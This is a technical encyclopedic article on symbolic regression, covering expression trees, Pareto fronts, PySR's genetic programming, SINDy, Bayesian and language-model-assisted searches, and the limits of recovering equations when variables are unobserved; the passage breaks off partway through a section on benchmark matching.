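# Symbolic regression: recovering readable equations from data, and its limits when variables are unobserved

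## What symbolic regression is and what it is compared with

Symbolic regression fits data by having a computer search for both a formula and the numbers in it. The result is a closed-form equation, meaning a finite expression built from named variables, constants and standard operations such as addition or the square root. Scientists use the method to look for laws in measurements, and for more routine tasks such as replacing a slow simulation with a formula that gives nearly the same answers.

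In ordinary regression, a person picks the form of the equation and the computer finds the constants that fit the data best, whereas symbolic regression also searches for the form. For example, let $a$ be a planet's average distance from the sun, with the Earth's distance as the unit, and let $T$ be its orbital period in years. Fitting a straight line to the six planets that Johannes Kepler knew gives roughly $T = -2.23 + 3.18a$. This line has the smallest squared error of any straight line, yet it gives Mercury an orbital period of about minus one year. A better fit requires a different form, such as Kepler's third law, $T = \theta a^{3/2}$, where the constant $\theta$ equals 1 in these units. Kepler found the law by looking for patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations, which Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*,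 describes as symbolic regression done by hand.

Ordinary regression fixes a function $f$ and looks for the constants $\theta$ that make $f(x, \theta)$ match the observed $y$. Symbolic regression looks for $f$ and $\theta$ together. Sparse regression falls between the two because a person supplies candidate terms and the computer builds a weighted sum from a few of them.

### Expression trees and the Pareto front

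Most search programs store a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branches and variables or constants at the leaves. Here is Kepler's law, written as $\theta \times (a \times \sqrt{a})$:

```
      ×
     / \
    θ   ×
       / \
      a   √
          |
          a
```

A program computes Jupiter's period by working up the tree from the leaves. Jupiter's distance is 5.203 and its square root is 2.281. Their product, multiplied by $\theta = 1$, is 11.87 years, and the measured value is 11.86. Trees suit a search because the program can replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula.

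A person still has to choose which operations the formula may use, though the search chooses the formula itself. If the list contains only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, no tree equals $a^{3/2}$, and the search can at best find a ratio of polynomials that passes close to the six points. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* that too short a list can exclude the right equation, while too long a list makes the search unmanageable or invites formulas that fit the noise. They advise choosing the operations based on knowledge of the system.

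The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the formula's outputs $\hat{y}_i$ and the data $y_i$. To compare results across datasets with different units, researchers often report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the data}},$$

where the variance is the mean squared error of a formula that always guesses the average of the data. A perfect fit scores 1, and a formula no better than always guessing the average scores 0. The straight line for the planets scores about 0.985, which would look excellent in many fields, negative year and all.

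Error alone is not enough to choose a formula. A polynomial with six free constants passes exactly through all six planets, but we learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore also measure complexity, usually as the number of nodes in the formula's tree. These are five candidate formulas for the planets, each with its best constants. The error is the root mean squared error.

| Formula | Nodes | Error (years) |
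|---|---|---|
| $T = \theta$ | 1 | 10.6 |
| $T = \theta a$ | 3 | 2.1 |
| $T = \theta_0 + \theta_1 a$ | 5 | 1.31 |
| $T = \theta \times a \times a$ | 5 | 1.34 |
| $T = \theta \times a \times \sqrt{a}$ | 6 | under 0.01 |

A formula is on the Pareto front if no other candidate improves on its size or error without being worse on the other. The formula $\theta \times a \times a$ is not on the front, because the straight line has the same size and a slightly smaller error, but the other four are. To choose among them, people commonly look for an "elbow", the point where simplifying the formula one step further loses the most accuracy. Here the elbow is clearly at six nodes, since going down to five multiplies the error by more than a hundred.

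Real data seldom give such a clear result, and the node count is only a convention. Cranmer points out that a dilogarithm, which is common in particle physics, would look bizarre in a formula about fluids, so he lets users of the PySR program set their own complexity value for each operation. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, finds no consensus on how to measure size or simplicity. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, go further, objecting that the error measure, the complexity measure and the elbow are all rules of thumb. They would replace all three with a single probability for each formula.

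### Systems that change over time

Each planet contributes a pair of numbers, and the order of the pairs doesn't matter. Unordered inputs and outputs like these are called sample data. Many scientific records instead follow one thing as it changes.

A dynamical system is anything whose present condition determines how it will change next, and the state variables are the quantities that make up that condition. In the textbook model of predators and prey there are two of them, say the number of hares, $x$, and the number of lynxes, $y$. A record of both, month after month, is a trajectory. The rate of change of the hares, written $\dot{x}$, is the speed at which their number is growing or shrinking at a given moment, in hares per month. A differential equation gives such a rate in terms of the state:

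$$\dot{x} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \dot{y} = \delta xy - \gamma y.$$

Hares breed in proportion to their number ($\alpha x$) and die in proportion to how often hares and lynxes meet ($\beta xy$). Lynxes are born in proportion to those meetings ($\delta xy$) and die in proportion to their own number ($\gamma y$). Applying the equations in many small steps from given numbers of both animals produces populations that rise and fall in cycles, with the lynxes peaking after the hares.

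With a trajectory, the order of the data matters, and the search is for the differential equation behind the curve. In principle this reduces to the sample-data problem, since one can pair each state with its rate of change and look for a formula that connects them. But *ODEFormer* (d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues, 2023) explains that observers usually record only the states, so the rates have to be estimated from neighbouring points. Suppose a survey finds 40 hares one month and 46 the next. The estimated rate is 6 per month, but if each count may be off by 2, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 10. A small error in the counts can therefore produce a large error in the rate that the formula must match, and uneven or missing survey dates make it worse.

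### Formulas and neural networks

A neural network is the common alternative when nobody knows the form of a relation. It is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The results become the inputs to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the data.

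A network is a formula too, since someone could write out all its arithmetic, but it may have millions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything an astronomer has a name for. With $T = \theta a \sqrt{a}$, the astronomer can see that a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long to orbit, check the units, ask what happens at very large distances, and compare the expression with a theory. *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) makes the same point about physics generally, noting that the output of symbolic regression is in the same language as the models physicists already use.

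Bartlett and colleagues recommend neural networks over symbolic regression where accuracy is the only concern or where many entangled inputs matter, provided there are enough data to train them. They expect a formula to hold up better outside the range of the data if it at least approximately captures the real relation, but say it can fail dramatically if it does not.

### Predicting, recovering, explaining

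Prediction, recovery and explanation are separate achievements, though a formula's readability makes it easy to treat a good fit as a discovery. A formula predicts well if its outputs come close to data not used in the fitting. Recovery means finding the true equation, up to algebraic rewriting. Explaining the observed relation requires knowing the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and the interactions among them that produce it.

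A formula can predict data perfectly without recovering the law that produced them. Newton's gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, reproduces the motion of a single planet on a perfectly circular orbit. So does a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to the distance, if its stiffness is set so that the two forces are equal on that circle. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) uses this pair as an example of equations that no method can separate from such data. A search that rewards short formulas will pick the spring, because along the $x$ direction its pull is a constant times $x$, while gravity's is a constant times $x/r^3$, with $r$ the distance from the sun. A second planet farther out would distinguish the two laws, because every orbit takes the same time under the spring law, whereas under gravity the outer planet takes longer.

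Gallo and colleagues also produced this kind of failure in a simulation. They simulated Lorenz-84, a three-variable model of the atmosphere, and gave a sparse-regression program a list of candidate terms that left out every true one. On two of five trajectories from a regime of small, regular oscillations, the resulting equation still reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 on held-out data. The set-up is artificial, since researchers rarely exclude every correct term, but it shows that a perfect score does not prove the program has recovered the true equation.

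Recovery can be tested only when the correct equation is already known. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the rediscovery of known formulas, up to symbolic equivalence, as an accepted test. D'Ascoli and colleagues question the symbolic comparison because algebra software does not always simplify two equal expressions to the same form, and an equation with one negligible extra term counts as wrong even though its outputs are practically identical. They prefer to compare the equations' numerical outputs over a relevant range, which is more reliable but closer to measuring prediction.

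Even an exact recovery can leave the mechanism open. Kepler's law works equally well backwards, as $a = T^{2/3}$, yet no one thinks that the length of its year puts a planet where it is. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a standard example from the philosophy of science: given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow or the shadow from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Newton supplied what Kepler's formula lacked, a force between sun and planet, and from it derived

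$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM},$$

with $M$ the mass of the sun and $G$ a universal constant. This equation covers cases Kepler had no data on, such as planets of a heavier star.

The same point applies to interventions. A sine wave fitted to the hare numbers might forecast the next cycle quite well, but a warden couldn't use it to predict what happens after shooting half the lynxes, because it has no variable for lynxes. The differential equations include the lynxes, along with a term for each thing the animals do.

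In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the law of gravity that explains them, as Newton did. After training on simulated orbits, it predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. But when they trained it further to output forces, those forces followed no sensible law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did obtain Newtonian forces from a transformer after three design changes, one of which limited its input to the most recent positions. Neural networks therefore don't inevitably fail at this task, though Liu and colleagues knew in advance which law they were looking for.

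Posner and colleagues concede that many different equations can fit the same data, and consider a preference for simple ones essential for choosing among them. *AutoSR* (2026) is more cautious, stating that neither a low error nor a short expression establishes that a formula has the intended scientific meaning. The spring and planet examples support this. In biology, Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026) also find, in *SysBio-SR*, that equations can closely match a system's curves and still contain the wrong reactions.

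### What the record leaves out

So far the data have included every quantity that matters, but often one is missing. A hidden variable is an unmeasured quantity that affects the data, like an open window in a log of a room's temperature. A hidden constant is an unrecorded quantity that stays fixed within one system but may differ between systems. For example, one oven may run ten degrees hot and another five degrees cold. An observation gap is a stretch of time or a range of conditions without measurements. Someone who takes off a fitness watch every night has no heart rates for sleep, and someone who wears it only on flat ground has none for hills.

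For the planets, the hidden constant is the mass of the star. Around a star with a quarter of the sun's mass, a planet at the Earth's distance takes two years to complete an orbit. Within one planetary system, the mass is the same for every planet, so it is absorbed into $\theta$ and the fit recovers the correct form of the law. In a table that pools planets of several stars without listing the masses, the Earth's distance appears with a period of one year and again with a period of two years, and no function of distance alone can fit both.

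If nobody counts the lynxes, they become a hidden variable. The record will then show 40 hares both when their number is growing and when it is falling, so the hare count alone does not determine its rate of change. As d'Ascoli and colleagues note, an equation that makes the rate of a single variable depend only on that variable cannot oscillate, so a search restricted to such equations will never reproduce the cycle. A search that may also use the date can return something like the sine wave, which fits the record but leaves out the lynxes that drive the cycle.

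### History

Attempts to automate the search for formulas date from the 1970s, when Pat Langley began the BACON programs. They combined measured quantities into ratios and products and looked for a combination that stays constant, such as $a^3/T^2$ for the planets. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that BACON mattered less for the laws it rediscovered than for showing that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery as explicit steps. In 1992 John Koza popularised genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidates stored as trees, alters and recombines them, and favours those that fit well. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson made the approach widely known in 2009 with Eureqa, a program that found physical laws in recorded motion, including that of a double pendulum. Eureqa was free at first but never open source, and Cranmer reports that it has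 since become proprietary and fallen out of common use in the sciences. Open tools replaced it, including gplearn in 2016 and PySR, which Cranmer first released in 2020. By April 2025 the field was large enough for a two-day meeting at the Royal Society in London, where, according to Bartlett and colleagues, participants stressed that a formula should not be judged by its mean squared error alone.

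## How the methods search for an equation

A computer can find a short formula by trying every candidate. With the four arithmetic operations, the square root, and only the distance $a$ and an adjustable constant $\theta$ as leaves, there are 72 expression trees of up to four nodes, including Kepler's $a \times \sqrt{a}$. At 30 nodes, the default limit in PySR, there are about $10^{22}$. Many of those trees are equivalent, just as $\sqrt{a} \times a$ is equivalent to $a \times \sqrt{a}$, but there are still far too many distinct formulas to test.

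*The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger et al., 2024) describes Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, a program that lists every formula up to a chosen length, uses algebra software to discard duplicates, and fits the constants in the rest. If the fits succeed, it finds the best formula within that length. For longer formulas, a program has to sample, and the methods differ mainly in how they pick the next formula to try.

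### Genetic programming, with PySR as the model

Genetic programming is the most common approach. PySR, for example, starts with small random formulas. Its *API Reference* lists current defaults of 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each, which differ from the defaults in the 2023 paper.

The program chooses each parent by tournament selection. It draws 15 formulas at random from one population and ranks them by error, with an adjustment for size. It takes the best with probability 0.982, and otherwise moves to the next formula and applies the same odds. A middling formula can win when the draw misses the better ones. Other programs use different rules, such as $\epsilon$-lexicase selection, which Aldeia studied. Under this rule, the program goes through the data points in random order and at each point keeps only the formulas whose error there is close to the best. A formula that fits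 Saturn very well and Mercury poorly can then become a parent, though its average error might have ruled it out.

The program copies the winner and mutates the copy at random. It may add a node, turning $a$ into $a \times a$, put an operation above an existing branch, turning $a \times a$ into $a \times \sqrt{a}$, or swap one operation for another, turning $a \times a$ into $a + a$. It may also rotate the tree, which regroups the operations, so that $(a \times a) + \theta$ becomes $a \times (a + \theta)$. Under the default settings, rotation has half of the total mutation weight, adding a node has 29%, and deleting one has 10%. About one time in forty, the program instead uses crossover, which exchanges branches between two parents. For example, swapping the $a$ in $\theta \times a$ with the $\sqrt{a}$ in $a + \sqrt{a}$ gives $\theta \times \sqrt{a}$ and $a + a$.

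Cranmer's method then replaces the oldest formula in the population, rather than the worst, so that the descendants of one early success don't fill the whole population. The 2023 paper also describes simulated annealing, a rule that sometimes rejects a child that fits worse than its parent, and does so more often as the search "cools". The current version leaves this off by default. Tolerating worse children matters because the search often reaches a good formula by mutating a bad one. In the planetary data, $a \times a$ has three times the error of $a$ but is only one mutation away from Kepler's law.

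After several hundred cycles of this, PySR simplifies the formulas with a few algebraic rules, for example by merging two constants that are added together. Simplifying after every mutation would rule out useful changes. The expression $a \times a - a \times a$ equals zero, but changing one leaf turns it into $a \times a - a \times \theta$, unless PySR has already replaced the whole expression with 0.

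Aldeia's thesis goes further with inexact simplification, which replaces a branch with a smaller one whose outputs on the data are nearly the same. This gives shorter formulas, but *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) notes that agreement on a limited set of points cannot guarantee that two expressions are equivalent. For a planet on a circular orbit, the distance $r$ never changes, so this method could replace $1/r^3$ with a constant and turn Newton's gravity into the spring law.

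PySR next fits constants. In each round, a formula has a 14% chance of going through BFGS, a standard routine that uses the slope and estimated curvature of the error to step downhill. The routine takes up to eight steps, then tries again from two other starting points. Early genetic programming had no such step. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli, 2026) recounts that a constant often kept its initial random value, so the search could reach a new number only by combining old ones, such as dividing 2 by 6 to get a third. Some current programs fit constants much more often than PySR. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (Kunjir, Popova and colleagues, 2026) describes PyOperon, which fits the constants of every candidate before scoring it and passes the fitted values on to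 the next generation.

At the end of each round, the populations exchange members. PySR keeps a "hall of fame" of the best formula found so far at each size, and copies from it replace about 6% of each population, or one or two formulas out of 27. Direct exchange between populations is much rarer. Between exchanges, the populations develop separately, so if one settles on a poor form, the others can still explore different ones.

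Without a penalty on size, formulas tend to grow for little gain in accuracy, a problem called bloat. Aldeia's thesis lists it among the long-standing problems in the field. The simplest remedy adds a fixed penalty to the error for each node, but the right penalty depends on the units and the noise in the data. PySR sets this penalty to zero by default and instead tracks how often formulas of each size have recently appeared, then raises the error it assigns to the common sizes. If 20-node formulas have become common in a population, a 20-node formula needs a much lower error to win a tournament, so shorter ones get more chances.

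### Choosing a formula for the planets

The six planets illustrate what the search has to compare. Their distances $a$ from the Sun (in units of Earth's distance) and periods $T$ (in years) are 0.387 and 0.241 for Mercury, 0.723 and 0.615 for Venus, 1 and 1 for Earth, 1.524 and 1.881 for Mars, 5.203 and 11.86 for Jupiter, and 9.537 and 29.46 for Saturn. This example compares three formulas without constants, again using the root mean squared error.

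| Formula | Nodes | Error (years) | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = a$ | 1 | 8.6 | Yes |
| $T = a \times a$ | 3 | 25.9 | No |
| $T = a \times \sqrt{a}$ | 4 | 0.0046 | Yes |

The middle formula is not on the front because $T = a$ is both smaller and more accurate. Nearly all of the middle formula's error comes from Saturn, for which it gives a period of 91 years.

The ranking changes once the program can fit constants. Multiplying $a \times a$ by $\theta = 0.33$ cuts its error to about 1.3 years, so it would be a strong parent in a population that did not yet contain the square root.

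To pick a single formula, PySR computes a score for each member of the front, the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{nodes})}.$$

Here the error is the mean squared error. By default PySR considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest on the list, and takes the one with the highest score. This is the front for the planets when constants are allowed:

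| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = a$ | 1 | 73.6 | 0 |
| $T = \theta \times a$ | 3 | 4.39 | 1.4 |
| $T = a \times \sqrt{a}$ | 4 | 0.000021 | 12.2 |
| $T = \theta \times a \times \sqrt{a}$ | 6 | 0.000018 | 0.07 |

The last formula, with $\theta = 1.0001$, fits slightly better only because it matches rounding errors in the data. Its score for the two extra nodes is close to zero, so PySR would return $a \times \sqrt{a}$. A user could get the six-node formula by setting the program to choose the lowest error.

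The front also depends on the allowed operations. With a power operation, $a^\theta$ fits at $\theta = 1.5$, so the same law appears with three nodes instead of four. This removes both $\theta \times a$ and $a \times \sqrt{a}$ from the front.

The example on PySR's home page uses data generated from $x_0^2 + 2.5382\cos(x_3) - 0.5$, with five input variables, three of them irrelevant. The search finds $x_0^2$ first. Adding a constant to it barely lowers the error and scores 0.01, while adding $\cos(x_3)$ scores 0.90. The full expression appears at ten nodes with no remaining error. The choice is easy because the data have no noise.

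### Why a search can throw away the right form

Since the program compares formulas by their error, a correct form with a bad constant can rank below a wrong one. Suppose a mutation produces $\theta \times a \times \sqrt{a}$ with $\theta = 0.3$. Its error is 9.1 years, so $T = a$ is both shorter and more accurate. In this case a fitting step fixes the problem, because the error falls steadily toward $\theta = 1$ from either side.

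Constants inside a function such as a sine are harder to fit. Suppose hare numbers rise and fall exactly ten times over a record, so that $A\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$ is the correct form. If the starting guess for $\omega$ gives roughly thirteen cycles, the candidate drifts in and out of step with the data, and the stretches that match nearly cancel those that don't. Lowering $\omega$ slightly hardly improves the fit. A method that follows the error downhill will stop at a shallow dip near twelve and a half cycles, where the best amplitude explains only about 2% of the variation, and the search will give the correct formula a very poor score.

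*When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a search rejects a better formula because of poor fitting. The study re-examined the rejected candidates from complete runs of LLM-SR, a system in which a language model proposes the formulas. After each rejected formula and the formula leading at the time were refitted with a better method, 22% of the rejected formulas had the lower error. The share was 48% for materials science problems, 6% for physics problems, and 66% in the worst single run.

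SAGE-Fit first separates out the constants that only multiply or add. In $A\sin(\omega t + \varphi) + C$, once $\omega$ and $\varphi$ have values, a direct calculation gives the best $A$ and $C$, so the program searches over two constants instead of four. It then tries 100 settings of the remaining constants and picks eight starting points whose output curves differ most from one another. Spreading out the constants would work less well, because very different constants can give the same curve, as in $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(x + 2\pi)$. It then runs a downhill fit from each of the eight points.

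Wang and colleagues compared SAGE-Fit with BFGS on 200 formulas from real searches, with a median of seven constants. They counted a fit as missed if its error was more than three times the lowest error reached by any method compared. BFGS missed 70% of the time from a single start and 54.5% from several starts. SAGE-Fit missed 9.5%, and took a median of 0.57 seconds per formula against 0.16 for single-start BFGS. SAGE-Fit's miss rate is somewhat flattering because its own fits were among those used to set the lowest error, but the BFGS miss rates are high either way. Inside four existing systems, under the same time limit, SAGE-Fit raised the rate of exact recovery in fifteen of sixteen comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

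*MOSAIC-SR* (2026) addresses the same problem by starting its fits from constants spread over several orders of magnitude. *rEGGression* (2025), a tool for exploring the formulas a search has produced, advises users to refit several times, and shows one formula whose score ranged from about −2.85 million to −1.62 million across attempts.

Redundant constants also cause failures. In $\theta_1 \theta_2 e^{\theta_3} a$ only the product of the first three factors matters, so infinitely many combinations of constants give the same curve, and the error has a flat valley instead of a single lowest point. *Local Optimization Often is Ill-conditioned in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022) found such redundancy in a large fraction of final formulas. Billa and colleagues therefore simplify each formula before fitting it.

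Wang and colleagues describe the rejected formulas as good structures, but they measured only that those formulas fit better after refitting, and a wrong formula with many constants can also fit very well. Billa and colleagues worry about the opposite error, keeping a wrong formula. If the program tunes every candidate as well as possible to the whole dataset, a wrong form can survive because its constants happen to suit that sample.

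Their method divides the data into five groups with different mixes of input values, fits each candidate separately in each group, averages the constants, and scores the formula with the averages. In a smaller example with two groups, fitting $\theta \times a \times a$ to Mercury, Venus and Earth gives $\theta = 1.05$, while fitting it to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn gives $0.33$. The average, $0.69$, fits neither group well, and using it raises the error over all six planets from 1.3 years to 13.9. Kepler's form gets $\theta = 1.0001$ in both groups, so averaging does not worsen its fit.

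Billa and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the extra error disappears for a correct formula whose constants the data determine. For a wrong formula, it usually persists. On artificial problems and ten real datasets, the method improved recovery and gave better accuracy for a given formula size. Fitting the pooled data several times did not have the same effect. The test can expose a wrong formula only if the formula's best constants change from group to group. On a circular orbit, the spring law has the same stiffness on every stretch of the circle, so it passes the test.

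### Sparse regression

Sparse regression avoids most of the trouble with constants, because every constant it fits is a weight in a sum, and least squares finds the best weights directly. In 2016, Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced the standard version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which is designed for systems that change over time.

Take the predator-prey equations with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.075$:

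$$\dot{x} = x - 0.1xy, \qquad \dot{y} = 0.075xy - 1.5y.$$

Suppose an ecologist doesn't know these equations but can count both hares ($x$) and lynxes ($y$) in nine valleys. The work starts with estimating rates of change, here by counting again a short time later. These are the estimated rates for the hares, in hares per month, with the true value in brackets where the estimate is off:

| | 5 lynxes | 10 lynxes | 15 lynxes |
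|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hares | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 20 hares | 10 | 0 | −11 (−10) |
| 30 hares | 16 (15) | −1 (0) | −14 (−15) |

The ecologist then chooses a candidate library, say $1, x, y, x^2, xy, y^2$, and computes each term for each valley. For the valley with 30 hares and 5 lynxes the values are 1, 30, 5, 900, 150 and 25, and the six unknown weights should combine them to give about 16. The nine valleys supply nine such equations, and least squares gives the weights that come closest to satisfying them all:

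$$\dot{x} \approx 3.33 + 0.82x - 0.43y + 0.005x^2 - 0.10xy + 0.02y^2.$$

This result is poor because the errors in four of the nine rates have spread to all six terms, and the equation adds 3.33 hares a month even when there are none.

Now the method deletes every term whose weight is below a threshold, here 0.05, which removes $x^2$ and $y^2$. It then fits the remaining four terms again:

$$\dot{x} \approx 0.00 + 1.02x - 0.03y - 0.10xy.$$

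The constant and the $y$ term now fall below the threshold as well. With those deleted, the next fit gives

$$\dot{x} \approx 1.017x - 0.101xy,$$

and no weight is small enough to delete, so the procedure stops. It has found the right two terms, with both constants within 2% of the truth. Running the same steps on the lynxes' rates, with the same library, gives their equation.

The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. A threshold of 0.08 would still recover the hares' equation but would delete the term $0.075xy$ from the lynxes' equation, leaving only the term for deaths. The weights also depend on the units. If the ecologist counted lynxes in thousands, the weight of 0.1 in the hares' equation would become 100. A term with a small weight can also have a large effect. In the first fit, the weight of $x^2$ was only 0.005, but with 30 hares that term amounts to 4.5 hares a month. Deleting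 it was right here because the refit was almost as accurate.

If the right term is missing from the library, the method still returns an equation. Suppose the ecologist leaves out $xy$, and suppose the rates are perfect. The best fit with the remaining five terms is then

$$\dot{x} = 20 - 2y.$$

This equation is short and has an $R^2$ of 0.86. But it makes hare population growth independent of the number of hares, and predicts that a valley without any animals will gain 20 hares a month. It is still a good approximation when both populations stay near the balance point of 20 hares and 10 lynxes. On a record of small cycles around that point, its $R^2$ would be close to 1, which is how Gallo and colleagues got perfect scores from a library that contained none of the true terms. The ecologist couldn't see this problem from the output, but could find it with a record of larger swings, since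 the errors grow with distance from the balance point.

A bigger library is the obvious precaution, but the number of terms grows quickly. Two variables give six terms up to degree two, while ten variables give 3,003 terms up to degree five, and many of those will be so similar over the observed range that the fit can't separate them. A library of this sort also can't, in general, include terms that have an unknown constant inside them. For example, lynxes get full, and ecologists often describe this by replacing $xy$ with $xy/(1 + hx)$, where the constant $h$ sets how quickly the lynxes reach their limit. Because $h$ is inside the fraction, it is not a weight, and the ecologist would have to guess its value before building the library. Wang and colleagues similarly describe methods of this type as fast and stable when the library is adequate, but limited by its design in what they can express.

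### Other ways to search

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, tries to break a problem into smaller ones. It uses the units of the variables to combine them into fewer quantities, then tries polynomials and a brute-force search over short formulas. If those fail, it trains a neural network on the data and uses the network to test for structure at points where there are no measurements. For instance, if shifting two positions by the same amount never changes the output, only their difference matters, and one variable can replace two. Another test asks whether a function of $x$ and $y$ is a product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$. The hares' rate $x - 0.1xy$ passes this test. It is 5 at 10 hares and 5 lynxes, and −10 at 20 hares and 15 lynxes, so the product is −50. Exchanging the lynx numbers gives −5 and 10, whose product is also −50. The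 products match for any two hare numbers and any two lynx numbers, so the program can look for $x$ and $1 - 0.1y$ separately. If the network is inaccurate, the tests can miss a symmetry that is really there.

Reinforcement learning replaces random mutation with a generator that improves through trial and error. In Deep Symbolic Optimization, as Kunjir and colleagues describe it, a neural network writes a formula one symbol at a time, from the top of the tree down. For Kepler's law the sequence would be $\times$, $a$, $\sqrt{\ }$, $a$. At each step the network gives a probability for every allowed symbol, based on the symbols directly above and beside the open position, and the program draws one. It fits any constants and computes a reward, $1/(1 + e)$, where $e$ is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the data. On the planets, the reward would be 0.29 for $T =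 a \times a$, 0.55 for $T = a$, and 0.9996 for Kepler's formula. After each batch of formulas, training makes the network more likely to produce the best few and ignores the rest, since the user wants only one excellent formula. A hybrid version gives each batch to genetic programming as a starting population, then trains the network on the best of the results. Kunjir and colleagues compared the basic version with PyOperon on known functions from polymer physics. For the force needed to stretch a model polymer chain, the largest error was below 0.15% with the basic version and 0.05% with PyOperon.

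Pretrained transformers need most of their computation before the user supplies any data. Developers generate a very large number of random formulas, compute data from each, and train a transformer to produce the formula from the data. Given a new dataset, the network produces a candidate formula within seconds, whereas genetic programming starts from scratch. ODEFormer, from d'Ascoli and colleagues, takes trajectories and outputs differential equations. How well this approach works depends on how closely the random formulas resemble the one behind the user's data, and the constants usually need further fitting. In *MOSAIC-SR*, the transformer produces only sketches of formulas, with empty slots for variables and constants. A separate search assigns variables to the slots, a least-squares routine fits the constants, and a local search starts from each of the best 24 formulas.

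Bayesian methods aim for a collection of formulas in proportion to their probability given the data, which is what Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend in place of an error, a size and an elbow. Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, approximate the evidence for a formula as

$$\hat{q} = \gamma^{N_\theta/2}\, L^{\,1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

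where $L$ is the likelihood of the data with the best constants, $N_\theta$ the number of constants and $N$ the number of data points. With 25 points, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and each extra constant multiplies the evidence by 0.45, so it pays for itself only if it makes the data about 2.7 times as likely. The method charges for constants and not for nodes. Bomarito and Leser gave all formulas the same prior probability, which means that a long formula without constants pays no penalty, although a user could choose a prior that favours short ones.

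Their program keeps 2,000 formulas and changes them by mutation and crossover, as genetic programming does. In the version of genetic programming they compare it with, a child replaces its parent only if its error is no larger. In theirs, a child with lower evidence replaces its parent with probability $(\hat{q}_{\text{child}}/\hat{q}_{\text{parent}})^{\phi}$, where $\phi$ rises from 0 to 1 during the run. A child with half the evidence replaces its parent 97% of the time when $\phi$ is 0.05 and half the time at the end, so the search ranges widely at first and settles later. They tried it on 25 noisy points from a bell curve, allowing only addition, subtraction and multiplication so that the program could not produce the true formula. The surviving formulas agreed over most of the range but disagreed in a few places, which a single best formula would not show. Bomarito and Leser suggest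 treating predictions in those places with caution and collecting more data there if possible. The probabilities are approximate because the program estimates the evidence with a shortcut that is less accurate for many common formulas.

Language models bring in knowledge from outside the data. In LLM-SR, the model writes a candidate equation as a short computer program with blanks for the constants, a numerical routine fills them in, and the model uses the scores to write the next candidate. LaSR adds a language model to an evolutionary search and builds a library of concepts to guide it. In other systems, the language model operates an existing search program. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents with separate roles, such as planning a search, diagnosing faults in the resulting equation and repairing the plan. The agents choose which variables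 and operations PySR may use, limit how it may nest them and supply starting formulas, but PySR's algorithm stays the same. Li and colleagues used a set of training problems to optimise the agents' instructions and the order in which they work, then kept both fixed for new problems.

A language model told that the columns are hares and lynxes would probably suggest the term $xy$ immediately, which is the help that the ecologist with the incomplete library needed. But it would do so because textbooks contain the predator-prey equations. They also contain Kepler's law, so rediscovering either one is little evidence of how well the method would find an unknown equation. To get around this, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used combines standard scientific terms with invented ones. Prior knowledge can also mislead when the system being studied departs from the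 textbook, because the search will then concentrate near the familiar equation. Measuring both effects requires problems whose answers are known but can't have been in the model's training data.

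## Tests on data whose equation is known

To test whether a method can recover equations, researchers choose a formula, pick values for its inputs, compute the outputs and sometimes add random noise. They give the method only the resulting table of numbers and check whether it returns the formula. For an easy problem based on Kepler's law, they could pick 200 distances, compute $a\sqrt{a}$ for each distance $a$, and give the method the two columns. A benchmark is a shared set of such problems, and a method's recovery rate is the fraction for which it finds the true formula.

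### Judging a match

A search may return Kepler's law as $\sqrt{a^3}$ or $a^2/\sqrt{a}$, so comparing the symbols one by one isn't enough. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, count an answer $\hat{f}$ as a match for the true formula $f$ if

$$f - \hat{f} = c_0 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{f}{\hat{f}} = c_1$$

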